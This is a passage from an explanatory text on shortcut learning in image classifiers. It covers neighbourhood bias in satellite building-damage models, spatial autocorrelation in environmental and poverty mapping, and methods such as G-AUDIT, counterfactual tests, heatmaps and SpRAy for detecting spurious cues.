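Isolated damage might be harder to recognise, so Guo and colleagues ran a counterfactual test that changed the neighbourhood but kept the building's pixels the same. They took 500 damaged buildings from damaged neighbourhoods and 500 intact buildings from intact ones. They cut out each building with a 4-pixel rim, from both the before and after images, and pasted it onto open ground in another scene. The new site had at least four labelled neighbours, either all intact or all badly damaged.

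The researchers report this test for seven of the models and for disasters other than floods. When they moved intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods, the models classified 73–87% of them as damaged. When they moved damaged buildings into intact neighbourhoods, the models classified only 11–23% as damaged. When they removed the buildings, the models classified 56–89% of the empty sites in damaged neighbourhoods as damaged.

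The models' predictions shifted towards the new neighbourhood for both damaged and undamaged buildings, which visible edges from the pasting could not easily explain. If the edges looked like damage, the models should still have classified the damaged buildings as damaged.

For comparison, the researchers trained a "tight-crop" model that received only the building and its 4-pixel rim. It labelled 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, but only 4–5% of the moved intact ones. The moved buildings therefore still contained enough evidence for a correct answer, and the other models gave it too little weight.

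### Two causes of missed damage

The tight-crop model also made errors that the neighbourhood shortcut cannot explain, because its input excluded neighbouring buildings. It missed 38–46% of real isolated buildings that had been destroyed, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed neighbourhoods.

Guo and colleagues attribute these remaining errors to the rarity of isolated damaged buildings, of which the training images included only 4,742, and to their appearance. A single collapsed house may look different from one surrounded by debris. Some labels may also be doubtful, because *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same dataset, found that buildings with different damage labels sometimes had roofs that looked the same.

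Some use of the neighbourhood is also reasonable. The tight-crop model flagged about 90% of the moved damaged buildings and 5% of the moved intact ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of damage by about 18. In a street where one building in 100 is damaged, a flag raises the probability of damage only to about 15% (odds of 18 to 99), so a classifier meant to maximise accuracy should still call that building intact.

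Relying on a building's surroundings to judge its damage is open to the same objections as relying on other reliable cues. An aid agency may consider a missed collapse much worse than a false alarm, and isolated damage is much more common in some disasters than in others. In the non-flood disasters in xBD, 10% of the damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye, after the earthquakes of February 2023, the figure was 43%. Gas explosions and missile strikes also tend to damage single buildings, so a model trained on xBD would give the surroundings too much weight in these cases.

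### Floods

In a flood, a building's damage label depends partly on its surroundings. The scale used for xBD counts water around a building as minor damage and a building surrounded by water or mud as major damage, even if the building itself looks untouched. A model that ignored the water would therefore be predicting something different from what the annotators labelled.

Restricting a model to the building and a narrow rim around it lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 for floods but only 0.01 for other disasters. Guo and colleagues therefore excluded floods from their claims about shortcuts.

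The exception covers only some of a building's surroundings. The definition includes water against the walls but not the condition of a house 30 metres away, so a model could still rely too much on neighbouring buildings in a flood. Surroundings are also part of the label after some eruptions, because the same scale counts nearby volcanic flow as minor damage. Deciding case by case which surroundings the label refers to would be more exact, but a rule based on the type of disaster is much easier to apply.

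### Combining evidence from three models

Guo and colleagues' remedy keeps the existing model and adds two smaller ones, which they call experts. One is the tight-crop model, and the other sees more of the building's surroundings but is trained so that they are an unreliable guide to the label. In about half of its training examples, the researchers kept the building's original label but replaced everything beyond a narrow rim with the surroundings of another building from the same disaster. They used software to blend the edges and hide the seam. Half of the replacement surroundings came from damaged buildings. The researchers also showed this expert five times as many examples of buildings whose condition differs from their neighbours' as it would otherwise have seen.

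They combined the models as a *product of experts*, which multiplies the probabilities that the three models give to each damage level and chooses the level with the largest product. This is the same as adding the logarithms:

score of a level = ln *p*(existing model) + ln *p*(tight-crop) + ln *p*(swap-trained)

Suppose a collapsed house stands among intact ones and, for simplicity, there are only two damage levels, "damaged" and "intact". The existing model gives a 10% probability of damage, the tight-crop expert 95% and the swap-trained expert 80%. The product for "damaged" is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.076, and for "intact" it is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.009, so the combined answer is "damaged". If both experts gave only 60%, the products would be 0.036 and 0.144, and the combined answer would be "intact", the same as the existing model's.

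This would be similar to adding log-odds if the three models supplied independent evidence, but all three receive the building, so its appearance counts several times. Counting it repeatedly would be a fault if the aim were an accurate probability, but here it helps correct the existing model's bias towards the neighbourhood. For floods, the researchers use the existing model alone, because adding the experts made five of the nine models worse.

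The remedy improved macro-F1 for all nine models, by 0.003 to 0.021, and greatly reduced their reliance on the neighbourhood. When the researchers repeated the moving test, the models misclassified 27–44% of intact buildings in damaged neighbourhoods as damaged, down from 73–87%. They recognised 42–54% of damaged buildings in intact neighbourhoods, up from 11–23%.

The gains on real isolated buildings were smaller. The average of the two success rates rose by 2.6 to 6.6 percentage points, mostly because the models gave fewer false alarms about intact buildings. Five of the nine models detected more of the isolated damaged buildings, one detected the same number and three detected slightly fewer. All nine still missed more than a third of these buildings. This is consistent with rarity and unusual appearance causing many of the misses, because reducing the shortcut does not add examples of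 isolated damage.

The results were similar in İslahiye, which none of the models had trained on. Three existing models found 1%, 31% and 32% of the destroyed buildings on their own, and 32%, 42% and 41% with the experts, so they still missed most of them. On the outskirts, where fresh snow had changed the surroundings of intact buildings, the experts reduced one model's false alarms from 11 to 2 among 38 buildings.

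The remedy did not help models find isolated damaged buildings in radar images. On BRIGHT, a dataset that pairs an ordinary image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it, five models detected only 7–11% of these buildings even with the experts. The tight-crop expert alone detected 12%, which suggests that a single damaged building leaves little trace in these images.

### Training on pasted buildings

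In 2022, Melamed and colleagues noticed the problem with isolated damage and proposed a simpler remedy. They took images of Palu, Indonesia, from before its 2018 tsunami and blended a single damaged building from afterwards into each one. A leading model's F1 for destroyed buildings was 0.82 on ordinary xBD images and 0.07 on these composites. The competition scored entries by pixel, so an entry lost little by labelling a whole block with one damage level.

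The researchers then trained the model further on composites, and the method appeared to carry over to real damage. On 45 real isolated damaged buildings and 45 undamaged ones, the model's F1 score rose from 0 to 0.51 for major damage and from 0 to 0.19 for destroyed buildings.

Guo and colleagues tested this remedy on a larger and more varied set of real buildings. They started with an ordinary model whose input images showed each building and some of its surroundings.

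| Model | Macro-F1 | Isolated damaged detected | Isolated intact recognised | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.785 | 58.4% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary model retrained with composites | 0.773 | 60.7% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| Tight-crop expert alone | 0.744 | 56.6% | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Swap-trained expert alone | 0.765 | 67.4% | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Three ordinary models combined | 0.799 | 59.1% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
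| Ordinary model with both experts | 0.796 | 60.7% | 79.5% | 70.1% |

The retrained model detected 88% of the pasted buildings in the synthetic test. On real buildings, it found slightly more isolated damage but raised more false alarms, so retraining had mainly made it more likely to report damage. Combining three ordinary models improved macro-F1 as much as adding the experts did but hardly helped with isolated buildings, so the experts' benefit there came from their design rather than from the number of models.

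The composites may have created a new shortcut. Only damaged buildings were pasted into them, so any trace of pasting predicts damage. They also never show an intact building in a damaged street, so they don't train a model to avoid the opposite error of labelling such a building as damaged. The swap-trained expert's images contain pasting around buildings of every damage level, in both kinds of neighbourhood, so a trace of pasting is a poor predictor of the label.

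The composites also lack variety. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the 8,027 image pairs come from only 131 source images and that all but one of the pasted buildings had major damage or were destroyed. The method had looked successful on the 45 real buildings from the same disaster in Palu, whereas Guo and colleagues' test included hurricanes, wildfires and other disasters.

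## Location, season and sensor in satellite mapping

Damage models go wrong partly because neighbouring buildings tend to be in the same condition. Forests, soils and household wealth also tend to be similar in nearby places. A model can therefore predict much of a map by recognising roughly where each image comes from, which works near the training locations but may fail elsewhere. The date of an image and the satellite that took it can mislead a model in a similar way.

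### Recognising the place

*Spatial autocorrelation* is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. A common measure is Moran's I, which Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial dependence between training and test sets*, apply to satellite pixels:

Moran's I = average of (*xᵢ* − mean)(*xⱼ* − mean) over neighbouring pairs / average of (*xᵢ* − mean)² over all pixels

In a row of six pixels where 1 is forest and 0 is field, the pattern 1 1 1 0 0 0 has an index of 0.6 because four of the five neighbouring pairs match. The pattern 1 0 1 0 1 0 has no matching pairs, and its index is −1. A value near 0 means that neighbours are no more alike than other pixels.

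Randomly splitting image squares from the same places between training and test data can inflate a test score. Suppose a region has 20 valleys, ten mostly forest and ten mostly cropland, and each valley's images have their own slight tint, unrelated to what grows there. A developer cuts 50 squares from each valley, 45 of which show its main type of land. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 squares at random for testing, about 40 squares from each valley remain in the training data. A model that memorises each valley's tint and main land type will be correct about 90% of the time, without having learned to tell trees from crops. If the developer holds back four whole valleys instead, their tints are new to the model and it will be correct about half the time.

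Karasiak and colleagues describe a 2017 contest to sort pixels into nine types of land cover using a series of satellite images. The winning entry used only the pixels' coordinates, not the images, and its F-scores were between 0.90 and 0.98.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare, are used to estimate how much carbon forests store. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) examined why such maps contradict each other even though their developers report good test results. They used logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, averaged over squares 1 km wide. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate,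 terrain and soil.

In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 folds, each a separate cluster up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average, same clusters | – | 82 |

The researchers also tested one square at a time, after removing all training squares within a chosen distance of it. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km.

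A second model given only the coordinates did about as well at every distance. The first model's 36 inputs were enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, so it could have used location, but as with networks that recognise a hospital, this does not prove that it did. The fall in R² with distance is stronger evidence that it did, because a general link between reflected light and biomass should hold more than 100 km away. There may also have been little else to learn, because the light reflected by a dense canopy barely changes above about 100 tonnes of biomass per hectare, and these forests averaged 296.

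A model can legitimately use location to estimate biomass between nearby plots. Ploton and colleagues accept that existing biomass maps are not necessarily wrong, but argue that they are probably no better than simple interpolation between measurements. Relying on location becomes a problem when someone applies the model to another region or a later year, or uses its inputs to explain where biomass is high. The researchers found the same pattern in a published world map of nematode worms, where a model with 73 inputs had an R² of 0.86 and one with only coordinates reached 0.80.

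Relying on location can make a model worse in new places. According to *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context*, a flexible model whose inputs reveal the coordinates can reproduce any spatial pattern in the training data, which makes it harder for the model to find the real relationship. Meyer (2019) reports that models given latitude and longitude directly could reproduce their training data but failed to predict new areas. These inputs also caused visible artefacts in the models' maps.

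### Tree species in drone and satellite images

Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, tested whether this problem also affects neural networks that use fine detail, which might avoid it because leaves and branches are real signs of a species. They used drone images of 47 forest plots in Germany's Black Forest. Each plot was 100 metres wide, and they cut its image into about 1,500 tiles, each 2.56 metres wide. They trained networks to outline ten tree species, then tested each network both on held-back tiles from the training plots and on tiles from seven other plots.

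Testing on the training plots overstated the F1 score by 27.9% when the network had trained on 10 plots, 17.7% with 25 plots and 14.6% with 40. Randomly flipping the training images or changing their brightness did not reduce this overstatement.

Tiles less than 20 metres apart were the most alike, and some probably showed the same tree crown. Part of the inflation is therefore leakage, as when one patient's images appear in both training and test sets. But even distant tiles from the same plot resembled each other more than tiles from different plots, which may partly reflect the light and season on the day of the flight. Kattenborn and colleagues recommend testing on several separate image acquisitions. In an earlier review, they found that more than 90% of comparable studies used random splits.

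Interpreting these results requires assuming that the stricter test is the realistic one. Karasiak and colleagues checked that assumption with a classifier that distinguished conifers from broadleaved trees in Sentinel-2 images. They trained it in the French department of Hérault and also tested it in two neighbouring departments.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hérault, half of the forest stands held back at random | 93.7% |
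| Hérault, one stand of each type held back at a time | 90.8% |
| The same, with no training stands within about 20 km | 82.1% |
| Tarn | 80.4% |
| Aveyron | 82.2% |

The test with a 20-km gap gave an accuracy very close to that in the neighbouring departments. Keeping each stand's pixels together was not enough, because other stands nearby were still similar.

### Can spatial cross-validation be too pessimistic?

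*Spatial cross-validation* is the general name for tests that keep training and test locations apart. It resembles the preserved-site method for pathology slides, but separates regions instead of hospitals. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that it does not measure a map's accuracy, which is an average over every place on the map, including the many close to a training point. Excluding those places leaves only the difficult ones, so the test tends to make the map look less accurate than it is.

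They recommend taking new measurements at randomly chosen locations. The average error at these locations is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, even if the data are spatially autocorrelated. Some of the locations may be next to training points, which doesn't bias the estimate because parts of the map are too.

To test ways of estimating a model's error, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate the real error. They repeatedly trained a model on 500 points and compared its real error with each method's estimate. Testing at new, randomly chosen locations gave unbiased estimates. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were spread evenly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial cross-validation methods overestimated the error,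 and the one that removed all training points within 350 km of the test point did so greatly in every case.

This result does not support the 0.53 from central Africa, because the logging inventories there form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found random cross-validation too optimistic for data like this. The spatial figure of 0.14 is probably too low for places near the inventories. So neither number is a good estimate of the whole map's average accuracy.

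Wadoux and colleagues also doubt that testing a model differs from testing its map. Kattenborn and colleagues reply that it does, because many developers want to know how a method will perform on images from places they have not sampled. Developers cannot estimate this from a random sample of the mapped area.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose a compromise. They measure how far each point on the map is from its nearest training point, then choose folds so that the distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. If half of the map is more than 50 km from any training point, about half of the test points should be too.

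They repeated the Amazon experiment with two more arrangements of training points. Their method, which members of the team had developed earlier, gave reliable estimates except when the whole map lay outside the training region. In that case, every form of cross-validation, including spatial cross-validation, gave estimates that were too optimistic. Predicting for a held-out part of the training region may be easier than predicting for a new region.

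| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How accurate is this map on average? | New measurements at random locations on the map |
| The same, without new measurements, when training points are spread evenly | Random cross-validation |
| The same, when training points are clustered | Folds matched to the map's distances |
| How well will the model work in a new region? | Data from whole regions not used in training |

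Linnenbrink and colleagues advise against reporting an accuracy for places unlike anything in the training data. They limit both the map and its reported accuracy to an *area of applicability*, where the inputs differ from the training data no more than the cross-validation inputs did.

### Season, viewing geometry and sensor

Separating places does not remove every shortcut. Suppose one team surveys wetlands in spring and another surveys cropland in August, and a developer pairs each survey with satellite images from the same month. The survey is then a confounder:

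look of the season ← survey → label

If the training images show wetlands in spring and cropland in August, a classifier could learn to tell the seasons apart and then label a wetland photographed in August as cropland. Testing on held-out regions would not reveal this if the two classes were photographed in those same seasons everywhere. The developer would need test images of both classes from the same dates.

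The same problem arises if most images of one class come from Landsat and most images of another from Sentinel-2, since the two differ in resolution and in the bands they measure. The angles of the sun and the sensor change the shadows and apparent texture of a forest, so they can also become cues, as the viewing angle did in the radar experiment with vehicles.

Season can also be real evidence. Winter wheat is green in early spring, when maize fields are usually still bare, so the way a field changes over the year helps to identify the crop. The images of every crop should still come from the same set of dates, so that the dates alone do not predict the label.

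*Land Art as a Big-Data Climate Sensor* (Cinbarcı and Kalaycıoğlu, 2026) shows one way to check for these effects, although it concerns correlations between image features and climate, not a classifier. The study used 1,744 Landsat and Sentinel-2 images of *Spiral Jetty*, an artwork on the shore of Utah's Great Salt Lake, taken between 1984 and 2025. Simple features such as average brightness rose and fell with the lake's level. But cloud-free images were more common in summer, and Sentinel-2 images began only in 2015, so month and sensor could have produced some of the correlations.

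The researchers used regression to remove the part of each image feature and climate variable that month and sensor could predict, then correlated what was left. They report that the main yearly relationships remained. This adjustment can remove too little or too much. For example, the lake reached its record low after Sentinel-2 began operating, so removing the difference between sensors may also remove some of the real change in the lake.

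### Poverty maps

Satellites cannot measure income directly, so satellite poverty maps rely on visible features that tend to accompany wealth. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) uses models to predict household assets, as recorded in the 2012 census, for 13,985 small divisions of Sri Lanka. The inputs include night-time lights, distance to roads and towns, population density, vegetation, land cover, mobile phone records and features that a neural network extracted from Landsat images.

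They measured the share of the poorest quarter of divisions that the model also placed in its poorest quarter, a measure that suits a government that can afford to help only some places. The best model found 83% of these divisions. Ranking by night-time lights alone found 45%, and ranking by population density found fewer than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

Cues such as lights and roads can separate towns from countryside well but fail to rank places within either. Suppose 80% of the poor places in a country are rural, compared with 40% of the others. By the formula for predicting disease from the hospital alone, a model that knows only whether a place is rural has an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.70, but it cannot tell which of two villages is poorer. A map's developers should therefore report accuracy separately for urban and rural areas. Phone data may have a similar weakness,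 because rural towers are further apart and neighbouring villages can receive the same values.

Algama and colleagues also found that errors were 10.8% higher in divisions whose wealth differed from that of their neighbours. The link was stronger in models that used only satellite data. One possible explanation is that these models smooth over local differences, just as damage models miss a single collapsed house in an intact street. However, the researchers have not confirmed the cause, and such divisions may simply be harder to judge.

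The share of poor divisions identified was only 4.1 percentage points higher with random splits than with whole districts held out. This gap is much smaller than in the biomass study, but it may understate the effect of location because adjacent districts can still be alike. The researchers also could not establish whether the network that extracted the Landsat features had already seen labels from the held-out districts.

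The target, an asset index, is also only a proxy for poverty. Its 25 poorest districts included 17 of the 25 that a separate estimate ranked poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss the other eight.

### Foundation models in new conditions

Geospatial foundation models learn from satellite images of much of the world, so one might expect them to cope better with new places and sensors. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight of them on 11 tasks. Each task paired a dataset like the training data with one that differed in a specific way, such as location, period, scale or sensor.

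The models did around 20% worse on the changed data, whatever their size, design or pretraining. They were about as robust as models pretrained on ordinary photographs, and even as networks trained only on the labelled data for the task. No model was best throughout. With all parameters fine-tuned, the top three models each came first for one or two of the five types of change.

Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) focused on location in *MMEarth-Bench*, whose five tasks are to predict biomass, three soil properties and which mammals live in a place. They set aside all the African data as a geographic test and randomly split the remaining data into training, validation and test sets. Africa is a realistic choice because field measurements there are scarce, so users often have to apply models trained elsewhere.

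All eight pretrained models tested still generalised poorly to Africa. Pretraining on several kinds of data helped when labels were few, but a network with no pretraining was competitive once it had enough labelled examples. The benchmark's 12 kinds of data include longitude and latitude, so a developer who uses all of them risks the overfitting that Meyer describes.

DSGR, a large set of satellite images for classification, also emphasises Africa and Oceania, according to the *DSGR* page of QCRI, the Qatari institute that helped create it. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) used DSGR to compare training methods designed for unfamiliar regions. These methods had similar, weak results. Ordinary training did better than recent specialised methods when combined with CLIP, a general vision-language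 model. So pretraining can help in new regions even if it does not close the gap.

Ranking models by combining results from different papers is risky. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model, benchmark and type of evaluation. Most of the scores agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by five points or more. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on the same task of mapping cashew plantations. Comparisons within EarthShift or MMEarth-Bench avoid much of this problem because a single team tested all the models in each benchmark.

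### Shortcut or unfamiliar terrain?

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new region for at least two reasons. It may have used a shortcut, such as a local soil tint, that no longer matches the label. Or the region may contain crops, soils or buildings that were missing from the training data, which could make even a classifier without shortcuts fail. A model that predicts soil acidity poorly in Africa could have either problem, and its score alone isn't enough to tell which.

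MMEarth-Bench's random test squares do not overlap the training squares but can lie close to them, which may inflate the score from which the drop is measured. Label frequencies can also differ between regions. Most benchmarks report only the total drop, not how much each cause contributes.

One way to check whether a suspected cue explains the accuracy lost in a new region is to remove the cue, retrain the classifier and test it there. In the radar experiment with vehicles, removing the background recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Moving a building into a different street, as in the damage study, tests the cue more directly. Both methods are hard to apply to location, because it leaves traces throughout an image.

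Developers can also compare the classifier's accuracy on images from the new region that resemble the training data with its accuracy on those that do not. Suppose overall accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If 60% of the new images resemble the training data and the classifier gets 85% of them right, its accuracy on the rest must be 47.5%. The similar images then account for 3 points of the drop (0.6 × 5) and the others for 17 (0.4 × 42.5).

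This split suggests a cause but does not establish it, because a classifier may also use a shortcut on unfamiliar images, and some images may look familiar only because they share the misleading cue. The cause matters because labelled images of the new crops or soils would help with unfamiliar terrain, whereas correcting a shortcut requires images in which the cue and the label disagree.

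## Finding spurious cues in datasets and trained models

Developers have to find a spurious cue before they can collect images in which it disagrees with the label, and many never look for one. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers, analysed 37 in detail and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

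Researchers can audit a dataset for spurious cues that a classifier could learn before anyone trains one. To show that a classifier actually uses those cues, they have to test it after training.

### Auditing the dataset with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT ranks a dataset's recorded attributes by how easily they could become shortcuts. It measures each attribute's *utility*, which is how much information it provides about the label, and its *detectability*, which is how well a network can read it from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

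Both measurements use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible values of a variable have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ − *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ − …

For a label *Y*, an attribute *A* and a network's guess *Â* at that attribute,

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

detectability = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *Â*)

Each is the amount by which learning the second variable reduces uncertainty about the first. The researchers also adjust utility for chance and for the number of categories.

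In the invented clinic with 500 malignant and 500 benign moles, a ruler appears in 450 of the malignant photos and 50 of the benign ones. Without information about the ruler, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Photos with a ruler are 90% malignant and photos without one are 90% benign, so knowing whether a ruler is present reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The ruler's utility is the difference, 0.53. If a network can tell whether a ruler is present 98% of the time, the ruler's detectability is 0.86. The day of the week could have the same utility if the clinic saw its suspected cancers on Mondays, but a network could not use the day because it could not detect it from a photo.

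A network might also predict the ruler indirectly, by recognising the cancer. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate attribute network for each label, one on malignant moles and the other on benign ones. They then pool the predictions, which can undo some of the protection. In the ruler example, two networks that learned nothing from the images could predict "ruler" for every malignant mole and "no ruler" for every benign one, and the pooled detectability would still be 0.53. Calculating detectability within each label is safer for an attribute with high utility.

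The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

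Image size and year were the highest risks, well above any patient attribute. The researchers had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the networks never received the original size. The networks probably inferred it from traces of the camera or clinic, for which size and year are proxies.

A utility of 0.05 is small, roughly that of a yes-or-no cue that agrees with the label 63% of the time in a balanced dataset. To measure the harm such a cue could do, the researchers trained a classifier on images with an added watermark that matched the label about that often, then tested it on images where the watermark always contradicted the label. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the watermark matched the label as often as in training. This is close to a worst case, since few real cues are as easy to see as a watermark or reverse so completely.

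G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have detected chest drains and hospital markers automatically, but it could not detect drains in a dataset that doesn't record them. The table above has no row for rulers, although they appear in many ISIC 2019 images. The ranking also cannot distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence. Age has some utility partly because skin cancer becomes more common with age, so a dermatologist has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

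### Testing the trained classifier

External testing shows whether a classifier does worse on data from a new source, but not why. It can also miss a shortcut that works in both the original and the new data, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about COVID-19 classifiers.

Subgroup testing is more specific. A developer might compare sensitivity for malignant moles with and without a ruler in the image. This requires labels showing which images contain rulers, and enough malignant moles in each group. A difference in sensitivity does not prove that the classifier relies on rulers, because doctors may put them beside larger moles, which are easier to recognise.

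A counterfactual test removes that ambiguity by changing one factor and keeping everything else constant, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes. Swapping the markers on X-rays and moving buildings between streets were tests of this kind. The shortcut test for age and race varies how the network is trained instead of changing the image.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, express the result as a single number, the *spurious score*. It applies to images that lack the cue and that the classifier does not already assign to the class linked with it:

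spurious score = images that switch to the linked class when the cue is added / all images tested

If adding a ruler to 100 photos that the classifier labels benign changes its prediction to malignant for 30 of them, the score is 0.30. A control edit, such as pasting in a blank strip of the same size, shows how many predictions would change from the pasting alone.

Adding a ruler to an image can test whether a classifier relies on rulers, but the tester has to suspect rulers first. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative for unsuspected cues, in which software searches for the smallest change to an image that would flip the classifier's decision. If the software repeatedly adds rulers, the classifier may be relying on them. The software may change several things at once, however, so the developer still needs to test the effect of rulers separately.

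### How a heatmap works

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours an image by how much each part contributed to the output. One way to calculate it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, as *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* gives it, unit *i* receives from each unit *j* above it

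*Rⱼ* × (*xᵢ* × *wᵢⱼ*) / (total input to *j*)

where *Rⱼ* is the relevance of unit *j*, *xᵢ* is the activity of unit *i* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between them.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, "mole" and "ruler", both equal to 1.

1. The first hidden unit computes 2 × mole + 1 × ruler = 3. The second computes 2 × ruler = 2.
2. The output is 1 × first + 2 × second = 3 + 4 = 7, so the first hidden unit receives a relevance of 3 and the second receives 4.
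3. The first unit's 3 points go to its inputs in proportion to what they supplied, giving 2 to the mole and 1 to the ruler.
4. All 4 of the second unit's points go to the ruler.

The mole ends up with 2 points of relevance and the ruler with 5. The total is still 7 because the method conserves relevance from layer to layer, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. A heatmap of this photo would show the ruler more brightly than the mole.

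Real networks also have negative weights, and the total input to a unit can be close to zero, which makes the basic rule unstable. Users therefore modify it. The study of noise-trained networks used four versions of the rule in different layers of one network. Different choices can produce different maps of the same decision.

### The case against heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether someone could use explanations to find a shortcut they did not already know about. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. In each dataset they linked one class to an artificial cue: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They kept the networks with a spurious score above 0.85, which certainly relied on the cue, and compared them with normal networks that scored below 0.1 for every cue.

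When networks relied on the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring identical maps as 1. On the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Normal networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the hand X-rays. On the dog photos, they scored between 0.73 and 0.81, while networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88. With one method, the normal network scored higher than the one that relied on the tag. A heatmap that highlights a ruler is a reason to run a counterfactual test, but is weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the ruler. It is even easier to wrongly conclude that a network ignores rulers, since a heatmap of a photo without a ruler cannot highlight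 one.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some of the participants had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
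|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw an explanation were more cautious than those who saw none, but their rating of 3 did not amount to rejecting the classifier. Only those who knew what to look for and saw a score for that concept rejected the bad classifiers. Experienced radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dog images, but expertise would not help them see an invisible cue.

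*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some explanations may help to detect cues nobody suspected, and proposes a measure of how well different kinds of explanation do this. But inspecting heatmaps one at a time is a poor way to extract the information they contain. Newer methods compare the explanations for thousands of images.

### Clustering the explanations

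*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look for unusual ones. SpRAy makes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a coarse grid and measures how similar each pair is. Spectral clustering then treats the images as points linked by these similarities and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researchers also plotted the images in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) bases this plot on an intermediate result of the clustering instead of the preprocessed heatmaps.

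Users of SpRAy do not have to name a cue in advance. In one well-known case, the method revealed that a classifier was recognising horses from a photographer's watermark. The watermark was easy to find because it always appeared in the same place.

Rulers are harder to find by clustering heatmaps because their position varies from photo to photo. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy to a melanoma classifier trained on ISIC 2019. The heatmaps formed a clear cluster for the black circle that some microscopes leave around a mole, but the photos with rulers were scattered across the plot. The rulers did form a group when the researchers clustered the relevance of the network's internal features instead of its pixels, because a feature that responds to evenly spaced lines can be active wherever the lines are.

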